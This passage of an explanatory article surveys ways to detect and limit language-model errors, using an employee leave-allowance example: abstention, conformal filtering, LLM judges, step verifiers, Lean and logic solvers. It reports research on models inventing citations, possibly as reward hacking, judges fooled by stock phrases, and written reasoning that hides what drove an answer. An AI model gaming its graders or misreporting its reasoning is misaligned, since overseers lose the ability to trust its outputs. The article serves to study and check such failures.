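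The rule works only if the confidence is calibrated. Suppose the threshold is 90%, so a wrong answer loses nine points. The assistant would then give the 200 answers in the calibration table that have a stated confidence of 95%. If 95% of them were right, it would gain an average of 0.5 points per answer. Only 85% are right, so it would lose an average of 0.5 points per answer.

In the 2026 experiment, telling models they would lose one point per error, rather than applying the same penalty without mentioning it, raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the consistency check raised all four models' scores further. But when the penalty was three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. *I-CALM* (2026) also encourages models to abstain based on their confidence, without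 retraining them.

### Replies to the guessing argument

In the newsletter post *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*, russabbott objects that OpenAI's summary of the research confuses generating fluent language with generating valid statements. This objection affects the account of pretraining but not the argument about scoring, which applies to anyone who takes a test.

It is harder to establish how much scoring contributes to hallucination in practice. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested the related idea that later training teaches models to produce citations that look good to anyone who doesn't check them. Naboulsi asked 12 versions of open models, taken from different stages of training, 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. Models that had gone through later training invented citations at a rate of 56.7%, compared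 with 4.8% for models that had only been pretrained.

Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in the models with later training but not in the original pretrained ones, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result. However, Naboulsi had predicted that later training would increase invention most where it was most tempting, and this didn't happen. The models may simply have been following the instruction to give citations. Naboulsi's verdict on whether rewards cause the problem is "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require changing the reward during training.

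Yona and colleagues emphasise a different obstacle, which is that models may be unable to separate what they know from what they don't. They argue that most progress on factual questions has come from models learning more facts. If models can't make that separation, better scoring would make them abstain more but also withhold many right answers. The 2026 experiment partly supports both explanations. Scores rose when the instructions stated the penalty, so the models had some information about their uncertainty that they weren't using. But scores were below zero at higher penalties, so the models either didn't have enough of this information or didn't use it well.

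### Removing uncertain claims to meet an error target

The threshold rule depends on calibrated confidence. Conformal methods instead use a set of marked examples to choose a threshold that meets a target error rate, and they work even if the scores are badly calibrated. Suppose the employer wants at most 10% of replies to contain a false claim, and has a confidence score for every claim, perhaps from repeated sampling. The procedure is:

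1. Collect 99 past questions and replies, and have a person mark every claim as true or false.
2. For each reply, write down the highest score of any false claim, or 0 if there are none. Removing every claim with that score or lower would leave only true ones.
3. Sort the 99 numbers from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.82.
4. In each new reply, remove every claim that scores 0.82 or lower.

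The guarantee comes from ranking the replies. Suppose the employer also marked the new reply and wrote down the highest score of any false claim in it. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, that number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at most a 10% chance of being above the 90th-lowest of the original numbers, and a false claim can remain in the reply only if it is. In general, with *n* marked replies and a target error rate α, the employer uses the number at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff. A stricter target needs more marked replies, and a target of 0.5% needs at least 199.

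The guarantee applies to replies on average, not to any particular claim. Suppose a draft contains "You joined in June 2025" with a score of 0.97, "You get 25 days" with 0.88 and "You can carry five over" with 0.41, and the 25-day figure is wrong. The filter removes only the last claim, so the employee still sees the error. This reply is one of the 10% that the target allows to contain a false claim.

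Because the error rate is an average, the errors can all fall on one group, such as employees with less than two years' service. The employer can prevent this by choosing a separate threshold for each group, which requires marked examples from each.

The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the marked ones. If the employer raises the allowance to 28 days for long-serving staff, "You get 25 days" becomes false for them, but its score stays high. The old threshold then no longer gives any guarantee. A new model, or a new group of users who ask different questions, can have the same effect. The employer then has to mark new examples and choose the threshold again.

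A conformal method can always meet its target by removing more claims, so weak scores lead to short or empty replies. Some versions withhold the whole reply instead of individual claims. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 example, *Mitigating LLM hallucinations via conformal abstention*.

### Abstaining and refusing

Abstention restricts what the assistant may output. Unlike a word filter, it uses an estimate of whether the answer is true. But it doesn't verify the answer, so the assistant may withhold right answers and give wrong ones.

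A refusal on policy grounds doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. If the employer forbids medical advice, the assistant should refuse to recommend a dose of a drug even when it is certain of the right one. Abstention for lack of evidence should end once the evidence is available. If the assistant declines to state an employee's allowance because it can't open their record, it should answer when the record becomes available.

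Users need to know whether the model has refused to answer or has abstained because it is unsure. "I can't help with that" might lead an employee to think that the question is improper, or that the company has no such allowance. "I couldn't find your start date, so I'm not sure. HR can tell you" explains the problem and what to do next. The employer should also log refusals and abstentions separately, because frequent refusals may mean the policy needs to change, while frequent abstentions may mean documents are missing.

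### What abstaining too often costs

Kalai and colleagues point out in a summary of their research that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But a model can make few errors just by answering few questions. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore separates coverage, the share of questions a model answers, from its error rate on those questions.

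GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA give an idea of how many right answers a model loses by abstaining. With no instruction about scoring, it declined 63.2% of the questions. When the instructions encouraged it to guess, it declined only 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8% while its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. By abstaining, it lost about a quarter of the right answers it gave when guessing and avoided nearly three-quarters of the errors. That is roughly one right answer lost for every ten errors avoided, which most employers would accept. The relative loss was greater in the consistency experiment, where Gemini 3 Pro lost about one right answer for every two errors avoided and GPT-5 lost one for every four.

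SimpleQA consists of hard questions, so these ratios don't carry over to a leave assistant. When most answers are right, a poorly chosen threshold withholds many correct answers for each error it catches. To measure this, the employer can have the assistant record the answer it would have given each time it abstains, then have someone in HR grade a sample.

A model can also give its answer and express doubt about it. Yona and colleagues propose "faithful uncertainty", in which a model's wording reflects how likely it is to give the same answer again. It would say "I am confident" if it would probably repeat the answer, and "I am uncertain" if it might well give a different one. Users would then get many of the right answers that abstention withholds, and an assistant could search for evidence when it is uncertain. Yona and colleagues also propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations,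 which would lower a model's hallucination rate without making any more of its answers right. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer would still sound confident.

Hedged wording helps only if the person relying on the answer sees it. An employee who reads "I think it's 25 days, but I'm not certain" might check with HR, but a payroll field that accepts only a number can't record that doubt. The assistant should therefore leave the field blank unless its confidence is above the threshold.

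## Checking reasoning step by step

A confidence score gives no reason for an answer. If the assistant shows its reasoning, a person or a program can check it. For the employee with 18 months' service, it might write:

1. You have 18 months' service.
2. Eighteen months is one and a half years, which rounds up to two.
3. Employees with at least two years' service get 25 days.
4. You therefore get 25 days.

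True premises guarantee a true conclusion only if the conclusion follows from them. A source check would pass lines 1 and 3, and line 2 is ordinary rounding. The conclusion is still false, because the rule applies to employees who have completed two years, and a rounded figure doesn't show whether this employee has.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Rounding to the nearest year gives most staff the right allowance. Ten months rounds up to one year, which gives 20 days, and 30 months rounds up to three years, which gives 25. The method fails only for employees with at least 18 but less than 24 months' service. If they ask 5% of the questions, the assistant will be right 95% of the time, and a small test that marks only final answers may include no failures. Someone who read the reasoning behind a correct answer could spot the fault before it affected anyone.

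*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a similar gap in a small study of models assessing cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Always predicting that the court would find a violation would have been right 77% of the time. The models matched that score in two of the study's three settings and got one more case right in the third. Although their accuracy barely varied, the quality of their reasoning, which law students rated separately, differed markedly between settings.

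### How errors accumulate

If an argument needs *n* steps, and each is right with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>:

| Necessary steps | Each step 98% reliable | Each step 99.5% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 98% |
| 20 | 67% | 90% |
| 50 | 36% | 78% |
| 100 | 13% | 61% |

Errors are rarely independent. If the assistant misreads a start date, several later steps may also be wrong, while other arguments contain no errors. If an argument has 20 steps and each is right 98% of the time, the chance that all are right could be anywhere from 60%, if no argument ever contained two errors, to 98%, if one wrong step always meant that all 20 were wrong. The final answer may also be right more often than the argument, because a question about leave has only two likely answers and a faulty argument can still reach the right one.

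Checking each step helps a great deal if the checker is accurate. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 20 are right is 67%. If the checker catches 80% of the wrong steps and somebody corrects them, the error rate per step falls to 0.4% and the chance that all 20 are right rises to 92%. But if the checker also rejects 1% of correct steps, it will raise at least one false alarm in 18% of the arguments that contain no mistake.

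A checker that has the same training, conversation or assumptions as the model can make the same mistake. When a model reviews its own answer, all three are usually the same. Solving the problem again from scratch by a different method leaves the least overlap between the answer and the check.

### Self-review

The easiest check is to ask the model to reread its answer. Rereading may catch a slip, such as a miscopied digit or a skipped part of the question. It is less likely to catch a misinterpreted rule, because the model will probably misinterpret it again.

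*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that nobody had reliably shown that models can correct themselves on general tasks using only their own feedback. Current models are much stronger, and many check their work while they reason. But a model's statement that it has checked its answer and found it correct is only another generated claim.

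A narrow question is more useful than a general request to check. In the Chain-of-Verification method, the model writes specific questions about its draft, answers them and then revises. The question "Is 18 months at least 24 months?" requires an exact comparison, so a model that accepted the original argument might still answer it correctly.

### A second model as judge

A second model that took no part in the conversation can read the whole answer and catch false steps, contradictions and conclusions that don't follow. Like any verifier, it can pass a wrong answer (a false accept) or reject a correct one (a false alarm).

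*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automated verifiers, describes two verifiers with opposite weaknesses. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Its test used artificially corrupted solutions, which may be easier to spot than natural mistakes.

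Some judges are swayed by how an answer looks. Single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average false-accept rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, but only to 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. All three are old models. This weakness matters most when a developer trains a model to win a judge's approval, because the training can reward these tricks.

The judge may also fail to notice a missing step. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 17 cases in which its verifier disagreed with GPT-5.4. The verifier was wrong in 13. In ten of those, it accepted a solution that omitted an important step, and in two others it rejected a valid argument that applied the same pattern of reasoning several times.

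### Grading proofs in ordinary language

Mathematical proofs are a hard test for a judge, because a proof can reach the right result and still fail. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested three inexpensive models on 1,000 attempts at problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had graded each attempt from 0 to 7, and Grayzel counted 6 or more as a pass. The judges saw the problem, the attempt and a correct reference solution. The published results imply these error rates:

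| Who decides | False accepts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 28% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 11% |
| Majority of the three models | 16% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10% | 19% |
| All three must pass the proof | 7% | 22% |

Requiring all three models to agree makes the check stricter, which suits a user who would rather recheck a good proof than rely on a bad one. Grayzel predicted that this rule would also match the experts' judgments most often, but on 600 fresh examples it only tied with the other ways of combining the models' judgments.

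The more expensive judge was not clearly better. On a sample of 200 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts' pass-or-fail grades 85.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B agreed 87.5% of the time and cost about a hundredth as much. The sample was too small to rank them.

The experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed even the strictest rule. That share depends on how many attempts are correct, which was about a third here. If only 5% were correct, a judge with the same error rates would pass 39 correct proofs and 65 incorrect ones in every 1,000 attempts. So when correct proofs are rare, a judge that looks accurate on a balanced test can be wrong about most of the proofs it accepts.

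The reference solution also makes the judge's task easier. Grayzel makes no claim about proofs without one, and notes that cheap judges trailed the best models by about 10% in accuracy in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), which provided no reference solution. Special training can also improve a small judge. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports 82.4% accuracy for its largest trained model on human-labelled proofs, and even its 8-billion-parameter version was competitive with judges from closed-source developers.

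A proof can be wrong even if a judge finds no error in it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in economic theory, makes this point about a verifier that tries to refute each claim. Surviving these attempts is evidence for a claim, but the claim may rest on a flawed assumption that the verifier also makes. The verifier's objections can be wrong too. Some arise only because it uses a different convention, so the guide treats each objection as something to investigate.

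### Scoring each step

A step-level verifier reads the problem and the argument so far, then estimates whether the next step is correct. For the leave argument, it might give these scores:

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| The employee has 18 months' service. | 0.99 |
| This rounds up to two years, so the employee meets the two-year threshold. | 0.15 |
| Employees who meet the threshold get 25 days. | 0.99 |
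| The employee gets 25 days. | 0.90 |

The average score is 0.76, which might pass. The lowest score, 0.15, is more useful because an argument fails if any necessary step fails. A reviewer can also use it to find the step that needs checking.

Early mathematics verifiers, from 2021, ranked whole solutions. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI reported that a verifier trained on human labels for each step chose correct solutions more often than one trained only on final answers. ProcessBench, a 2024 test with 3,400 cases, measured whether models could find the earliest wrong step in a solution or recognise that every step was correct. On its harder problems, verifiers trained to score steps often did worse than general models prompted to criticise the solution.

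A judge that stops at the earliest error doesn't have to decide how to grade later steps, which may follow validly from a false one. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* includes a prompt instructing the judge to read from the beginning and stop at the first false statement, logical error or unjustified leap.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests verifiers on mathematics papers with known errors. Its main scoring counts an error as found if the verifier names the faulty theorem or a part of it. A verifier could therefore get credit for naming the right theorem even if it misidentifies the mistake, so anyone who wants to repair the proof still has to read the verifier's explanation.

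Splitting an argument into steps can also hide a fault in how the steps fit together. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each human judge saw only one step. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their views of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. In the leave argument, "18 months rounds up to two years" looks harmless to a judge who can't see that the next line uses it to apply a minimum. A verifier should therefore see the whole argument even when it scores only one line.

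### Recomputing with code

Ordinary code can repeat a calculation without a language model, and it catches almost all arithmetic mistakes. But if the programmer had included the rounding rule, the code would return 25 days for this employee every time.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a strict program for checking mathematical answers with an 8-billion-parameter model used as a judge. The program made no false accepts in 400 responses, which puts its false-accept rate below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. In all 59 disagreements, the model accepted a response that the program had not. The model tended to give credit for unfinished work, while the program rejected some correct answers written in unusual forms.

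A program of this kind needs to have the right answer. When nobody knows it, code can still test a claim on examples, but a few examples may miss an exception. *Theorist Toolbox* describes simulations that ran with only one set of random numbers and warns that such limited checks can hide a problem. A leave formula tested only on employees with one, three and five years' service would pass despite the rounding error.

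### Solving the problem again by another route

A second solver can start from the question instead of reading the first argument. For the leave question, it could add two years to the start date, 1 June 2025, and get 1 June 2027. On 1 December 2026 that date is still six months away, so the employee gets 20 days. This method involves no rounding because it never converts months into years.

If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong. If they agree, both are more likely to be right, and how much more likely depends on how independent the routes are. Suppose each route gives the right answer 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and the only possible answers are 20 and 25 days. Both will be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so an answer they agree on is right 81 times out of 82. Most of that gain disappears if both routes rely on the same outdated handbook page.

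When two methods agree, that supports their answer but not the reasoning behind it. For an employee with 30 months' service, the rounding method and the date calculation both give 25 days. Comparing the two results correctly passes the answer but doesn't expose the flaw in the rounding method, which will give the wrong answer for an employee with 18 months' service.

### Is the written reasoning what produced the answer?

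Suppose the employee had written, "I think I get 25 days. Is that right?" The model might have adopted the employee's figure and then produced the argument about rounding to justify it. Written reasoning is called faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer.

Written steps can affect the answer, because they become part of the model's input. But the text shows none of the many calculations the model does for each token. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases the model had made up plausible reasoning to support a given answer, and the text alone did not reveal this.

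Researchers can test the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young then tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It averaged 53.9% for hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user, like the employee's "I think I get 25 days".

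These percentages depend on how researchers define acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning text but in only 28.6% of their final answers, so someone who reads only the final answer may miss an influence that the model had written down in its reasoning.

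### Planting a mistake in the reasoning

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether an answer depends on the written steps. They took questions that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had answered correctly, altered one step in its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the model then gave a wrong answer, they concluded that the altered step had influenced the answer.

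| Questions | Accuracy before any change | Wrong after a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The planted mistakes differed between subjects, so Jia and Mu also compared similar mistakes across subjects. Changing a number led to a wrong answer about 16 times as often in difficult multistep arithmetic as in school mathematics. They conclude that the written steps matter more when a task is hard for the model. A second small model showed the same pattern. A third, which had learned from a stronger reasoning model, was less likely to follow the planted mistakes.

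Jia and Mu think this is a problem for monitoring a model by reading its reasoning, because on easy questions the text may have little to do with the answer, and on hard ones a mistake may spread before anybody can intervene. The first concern seems overstated. A model that ignores a planted mistake can still work from the question and its earlier steps, so it may simply have recovered. The experiment shows that the answer didn't depend on the altered step, but it doesn't show that the original step misdescribed what the model had computed, and Jia and Mu don't claim that it does.

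A complete test of faithfulness may be impossible. *RFEval* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's "true" reasoning directly, so no measure can perfectly separate faithful reasoning from a justification made up afterwards. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that this is no reason to reject written reasoning altogether. Measured faithfulness can be much higher under other criteria, and a hint that the model never mentions may still affect its answer through the steps it writes.

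### Checking the argument whatever its origin

Faithfulness may not matter to somebody deciding whether to rely on one answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that a user can check an explanation's content without knowing how the model produced it. If the assistant writes "18 months is less than 24 months, so you get 20 days", and the premises match the employee's record and the rule, the argument is sound even if the model guessed 20 and wrote the reason afterwards.

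A sound argument for one answer doesn't show that the next answer will be right. If the model actually guessed, it may guess wrongly for a colleague with 23 months' service. An employer who wants to predict how the assistant will behave, or to find out whether it changes its answers when staff insist, needs either faithful reasoning or tests on many cases.

Zhang and colleagues also work out when a series of small checks justifies accepting a claim. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however persuasive the model's replies are. In their example, an organiser checks a conference schedule against one of *J* requirements, chosen at random. If the schedule breaks one requirement, the check finds the conflict with probability 1/*J*.

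Spot checks often miss a single wrong step. A reviewer who picks five steps at random from an argument of 20 will find the one bad step only a quarter of the time. Some problems allow much stronger checks. To test whether two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, multiply to give a third, *C*, a program can choose a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time, so it passes ten such checks less than once in 1,000 attempts. The program doesn't have to repeat the full multiplication or know where *C* came from.

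When people do the checking, each extra check gives a reviewer another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. An explanation can also do harm if nobody checks it. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of fact-checking in which explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

### One wrong sign in three manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

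These were research problems with no answer key, so someone had to check the argument itself to find the mistake. They could do this without knowing whether the text reflected the model's internal calculations. OpenAI had published the arguments in full, and the error was found in less than a day.

The two dependent papers also show the risk of checking a document by itself. A reviewer could have confirmed that every step in them followed from the construction and still missed the error that invalidated the construction. Counting the three papers as separate mistakes would also be misleading, because correcting one sign might have repaired them all or shown that none could work.

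OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions. A spokesperson said that the company welcomed mathematicians' review, corrected errors when it found them and withdrew papers that it couldn't fix. The 17 revised or withdrawn manuscripts were about 2% of the 722, but that count covers only the first days after release, so it is weak evidence of how many errors remained.

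A withdrawal also leaves the mathematical question open, because the conclusion of a failed proof can still be true.

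## Checking answers with formal logic and proof checkers

The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a wrong sign did not include computer-checkable proofs. If the model had also written the argument in a formal language, a proof checker would have rejected the faulty step.

A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a finished proof follows by fixed rules. A logic solver works out whether a set of statements can all be true together. Both work the same way whether a person or an AI model wrote the input.

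### How a proof checker works

Lean, introduced in 2013, is the most widely adopted proof checker in mathematics. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the problem it addresses as a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every result. This is the leave answer as a Lean theorem:

```
theorem leave (m d : Nat)
    (long : m ≥ 24 → d = 25)
    (short : m < 24 → d = 20)
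    (service : m = 18) :
    d = 20 := short (by omega)
```

*m* is the number of completed months of service and *d* the number of days of leave. The lines labelled "long" and "short" state the leave rule, where the arrow means "if … then", and the next line gives the employee's length of service. The claim is d = 20, and everything after `:=` is the proof. It applies the rule for short service and uses `omega`, a built-in arithmetic procedure, to show that 18 is less than 24. If the claim were d = 25, Lean would reject every attempted proof.

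Lean converts a proof into elementary steps and passes them to its kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects the proof. In the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe this design as a trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. Because the kernel examines only the steps, it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof. The kernel is also unaffected by a confident tone or a stock opening phrase, which can sway a model acting as judge.

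### The leave rule as a solver reads it

To test the assistant's wrong answer, software gives a solver four statements:

1. If *m* is at least 24, then *d* = 25.
2. If *m* is less than 24, then *d* = 20.
3. *m* = 18.
4. *d* = 25.

Because 18 is less than 24, statements 2 and 3 require *d* to be 20, but statement 4 makes it 25. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no values of *m* and *d* make all four statements true. It can also list the statements that conflict, which here are 2, 3 and 4.

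An answer that doesn't contradict the rule may still not follow from it. To prove that 20 days is right, the software replaces statement 4 with its opposite, "*d* is not 20". The solver again reports "unsatisfiable", so *d* must be 20. The software therefore needs to test both the claim and its opposite:

| Reply | Can the number of days be right? | Can it be wrong? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have 18 months' service, so you get 20 days." | Yes | No | Follows from the rule |
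| "You have 18 months' service, so you get 25 days." | No | Yes | Contradicts the rule |
| "You get 25 days." | Yes, with 30 months' service | Yes, with 12 months' service | Depends on a missing fact |

A solver is a larger program than Lean's kernel and may have bugs, but many solvers produce a certificate that a simpler program can check. The certificate is either a set of values that makes all the statements true, such as *m* = 30 and *d* = 25, or a proof that the statements contradict each other. Some questions are too hard for a solver to settle in the time available, and some kinds of question are undecidable, which means that no method always works on them.

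The rules can also conflict. Suppose somebody also encodes the outdated handbook page, which grants 25 days after one year. An employee with 18 months' service must then get both 20 and 25 days, which is impossible. Adding any claim about *d*, or its opposite, still gives "unsatisfiable", so the software could "prove" an allowance of 400 days. It should therefore test the rules together with the employee's facts for a contradiction before it adds an answer. Testing the rules alone would miss this conflict, because they don't conflict for somebody with 30 months' service.

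In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) found a related problem when they encoded 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. One requirement covered what to do if pressure in a vein fell below its lower limit. Another required the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, so under the encoded rules the first requirement could never apply, and an engineer has to decide whether that was intended.

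### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a check of this kind as part of its guardrails. AWS describes a process that relies on language models at both ends:

1. The customer uploads a document containing the rules, and language models extract variables and logical rules from it.
2. The customer reviews the rules, using a report that links each one to the text it came from, and tests them on sample questions and answers.
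3. When the assistant replies, language models translate the conversation into values for the variables, such as 18 months and 25 days.
4. Formal logic determines whether those values fit the rules, and the service returns a finding such as VALID or INVALID.

The reasoning check reports which rules support or contradict a reply, and it can point out a condition that the reply leaves unstated. Unlike the content filters that AWS calls "binary gates", it doesn't block anything. If an employer's software ignores the findings, it will still send "25 days" to the employee with 18 months' service. The software has to decide whether to release the reply, have the model rewrite it or ask the employee for more information.

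A VALID finding covers only what the variables capture. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the rules have no variable for whether a note is fake, the check might find the statement valid. Similarly, if the leave policy has variables only for service and days, "You get 20 days and can carry five over" might pass even though nothing in the policy allows carrying leave over.

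The check also relies on the facts it is given. If an employee with 18 months' service claims to have 30, a reply of "25 days" passes the check. The employer can prevent this by supplying the start date from the personnel record.

### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". A customer could take this to mean that 99% of the assistant's replies will be true, or that the check will recognise 99% of the true ones.

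*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that translates statements into logic to check whether they follow from a set of rules. Its "soundness" was above 99%, meaning that it almost never classed a statement as valid when it didn't follow from the rules. Where correctness matters most, the system translates a statement several times and checks that the translations agree.

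Soundness in this sense measures only false accepts. Suppose the leave assistant gives 1,000 replies, of which 100 are wrong, and the check passes 1% of the wrong ones, or one reply. Its soundness is the same whether it confirms 800 of the 900 correct replies or only 90, but in the second case somebody would have to check the other 810 correct replies another way.

The figure also measures agreement with the rules the customer supplied, even if those rules are out of date.

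### How translation goes wrong

The translation into logic, called autoformalization when a machine does it, is the weakest part of these systems. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, found that language models mostly write grammatically correct formulas but often get the meaning wrong.

A solver has no access to what the symbols mean. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* that a symbol named "Cube" could stand for any property, and that renaming it "P<sub>1</sub>" leaves the logic unchanged. In the leave rule, *m* is meant to count completed months, but the solver can't check that it does. If a model rounds 18 months up to two years and sets *m* to 24, the solver will prove that the employee gets 25 days.

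The choice of symbols also limits what anyone can check. Brunello and colleagues give three ways to encode "Every student passed some exam". One treats "passed some exam" as a single property, so it can't express which exam a student passed. Another includes grades. All three may be acceptable translations, but only the one with grades can be used to answer questions about grades. The fake doctor's note passes the check because its encoding also leaves out the information needed to reject it.

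Sometimes the original sentence is ambiguous. To detect this, Hall and Eiers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each dialysis requirement several times and used a solver to test whether the translations were equivalent. For 12 of the 64 requirements, the translations differed in meaning. For a temperature range of 33°C to 40°C, one translation included both endpoints, another excluded both, and a third included only 40°C. The solver identified 33°C and 40°C as the temperatures where the translations differed. After the model reworded the 12 requirements to remove the ambiguity, its translations of each one were equivalent.

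An employer could use this method on a handbook that promises 25 days "after two years". One translation might require at least 24 months' service and another more than 24, and the solver would find that they differ only for an employee with exactly 24 months. But, like semantic entropy, the method would miss an error that the model made every time. Someone at the employer also has to confirm that the clearer wording matches the intended policy.

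A solver's counterexamples can also help a model correct its answers. Hall and Eiers asked a model 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in particular situations, and the solver confirmed 55.4% of its answers. Telling the model which requirements a rejected answer violated raised this to 80.0%, and also showing it a specific case in which the answer failed raised it to 98.5%. The solver checked the answers against the encoded requirements, so the improvement doesn't show that the encoding was right.

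### Translating a rule there and back

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested translations without needing a correct version to compare them with. They used 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting, fishing and wildlife rules from Texas law. For each rule:

1. A model translated the text into logic.
2. The model translated the formula back into English, without seeing the original text.
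3. The model translated that English into logic again.
4. A solver tested whether the two formulas were equivalent.

When they weren't, a model judged which translation was wrong, and the software repaired it and tried again up to three times. Separately, a small, older language model compared the original rule with the English version from step 2 and flagged pairs that seemed unrelated or contradictory.

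| Rules and model | Equivalent before repair | Equivalent after repair | Flagged, if equivalent | Flagged, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

The mistake could be in either of the later translations, so the low agreement before repair doesn't mean that a third to a half of the original formulas were wrong. Rules that still failed after repair were about 1.5 to 2.5 times as likely to be flagged as those that passed, so the test does carry information about meaning.

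It also misses a lot. Most rules passed, so most of the flagged ones had passed too. The percentages imply 80 flagged results across the four rows, 57 of them from rules with equivalent formulas. Some of these are probably false alarms, since the model that flagged them is easily misled by how many words two texts share.

Amrollahi and colleagues explain how a wrong formula can pass. Suppose a model translates the leave rule into a formula but drops "and 20 days to everyone else". Translating the formula back into English gives "Employees with at least two years' service get 25 days," and translating that sentence again produces the same incomplete formula. The formula passes because the two versions are equivalent, but neither contradicts an answer of 25 days for somebody with 18 months' service.

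The rules that no repair method could fix often had exceptions, nested conditions or a number that depended on something else. Simpler rules did better in a similar test by Hall and Eiers, where all 64 dialysis requirements passed, as did 135 of 144 requirements for a drug pump before any repair. Many of those requirements were short if-then statements, and the researchers had first clarified ambiguous wording.

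The best way to check the formula for a rule as short as the leave rule is to have someone who can read logic compare it with the policy. Amrollahi and colleagues consider this impractical for the Texas laws, which needed a vocabulary of nearly 200 terms.

### Turning the verdict back into a sentence

After the solver finishes, a language model often writes the answer that the user reads, and it can introduce another error. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, note that a solver's certificate covers the verdict but not the model's description of that verdict. When misleading text was present, the models they tested sometimes repeated the verdict correctly and then gave the user the opposite conclusion.

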